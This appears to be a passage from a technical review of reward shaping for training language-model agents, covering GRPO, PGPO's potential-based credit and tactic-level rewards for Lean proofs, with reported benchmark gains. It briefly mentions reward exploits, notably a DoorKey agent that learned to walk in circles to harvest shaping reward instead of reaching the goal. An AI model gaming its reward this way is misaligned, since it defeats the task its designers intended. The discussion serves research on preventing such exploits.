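Many language models are trained without a critic. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its return minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every action in an attempt gets that score.

An exact potential has no effect on GRPO. All attempts start in the same state, so shaping shifts their returns by the same amount and every score stays the same. GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO, also compares actions taken in the same state by the returns that followed them, so the potential cancels there too.

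Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, therefore use potential differences differently. Their potential for a state is the average return of all visits to it within a group of attempts. They credit each action with Φ(s') − Φ(s), compare that credit with the credit for other actions in the same state, and add the result to GiGPO's same-state score. Nothing later cancels this credit, and they say explicitly that they don't claim policy invariance.

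The method can distinguish good actions from bad ones in failed attempts. In one household task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The agent stood in front of the closed cabinet in several attempts that later failed. GiGPO's same-state comparison gave all of its actions there the same negative score. With the potentials, opening the cabinet earned 0.70 and walking to a countertop earned −0.20.

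This is close to what a critic does. If Φ were the exact value of each state under the current policy, the difference would on average equal the action's true advantage, so it wouldn't lead the agent away from the task. Giving up the formal guarantee is therefore less risky here than with an arbitrary bonus, although the averages come from a limited number of visits and the method rescales the differences.

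In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the potentials raised a small model's success rate from 89.7% to 93.0% on familiar tasks and from 83.7% to 88.7% on unfamiliar ones. These gains required reducing the potentials' weight on tasks the model already did well. Without that adjustment, success on familiar tasks fell to 87.6%, below the 89.7% reached without potentials. The extra calculation took at most 0.25% of training time. The success rates were measured after equal amounts of training, so they don't show how many steps were saved. HGPO, another recent method, did better on unfamiliar tasks.

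Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, also modify GRPO. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, a proof consists of commands called tactics. Each tactic in a correct proof gets 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and each one from the error onwards gets −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's success rate from these numbers and add the result to GRPO's score at the first token of each tactic.

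Kim and Yun interpret these rewards as an approximation of potential-based shaping, in which the potential of an unfinished proof is the probability that it can still be completed. The rewards follow that potential only roughly, since a valid tactic in a failed proof gets −0.05 whether it brought the proof closer to completion or led to a dead end. They also avoid summing rewards over later tactics, because doing so made training unstable.

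With 64 attempts per problem, the tactic rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter prover's solve rate on the MiniF2F benchmark from 56.7% to 59.2%. GRPO alone raised it about half as much. On the ProofNet benchmark, neither method improved the solve rate with 64 attempts, but with 32 attempts the tactic rewards raised it from 17.2% to 18.6%, compared with 17.4% for GRPO alone. The rate of correct proofs during training also rose more with the tactic rewards than with GRPO alone.

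### The arguments for and against the constraint

Critics of the constraint can argue that it protects an optimum that a finite training run never reaches. MiRA's web agent still failed more than half of its tasks after six rounds of training, so its designers had more reason to care about what it learned in those rounds than about the policy it might eventually reach. A reward change can also greatly harm learning without changing the best policy. Zheng, Sun and colleagues lowered GiGPO's reward for a failed attempt from 0 to −10 and kept the reward for success at 10. Without discounting, this change can't affect which policy is best, yet success on familiar household tasks fell from 90% to 51%.

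But short runs also need protection from exploits, because an exploit is often easier to learn than the task. The DoorKey agent learned to walk in circles within 3,000 episodes, while agents with only the task reward hardly ever reached the goal in that time. With a potential-based reward, the agent would never have gained anything by circling.

Good potentials are hard to specify, which is another objection to the constraint. But good unrestricted rewards are just as hard to specify, and a poor potential at least leaves the optimal policy unchanged. MiRA had already learned a measure of progress that could have served as a potential. A language model that can write a reward function can also write a function that rates states, and the training program can compute the differences between ratings. Designers who already have a reward could try converting it with the methods developed for exploration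 bonuses.

The choice of learner is a better reason to reject the constraint. With SAC, Müller and Kudenko's potential was at least as useful as the same scores given directly. With GRPO, an exact potential contributes nothing, so the constraint would remove the benefit of shaping. Designers who use GRPO can add a critic, use the differences, as PGPO does, or accept a reward without the guarantee.

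For learners that can use a potential, the constraint requires only one subtraction per step and a potential of zero at the end of the episode, and it makes an inaccurate judge less dangerous. Without it, designers have to watch for exploits, which took Wang, Tang and colleagues up to 1,500 episodes per reward and still produced false warnings. Hounwanou and colleagues therefore reasonably recommend that designers use a potential or justify the alternative. The way GRPO compares attempts justifies PGPO's departure from the exact form, but MiRA's designers could have justified theirs better by pointing to what their agent learns from failed attempts.
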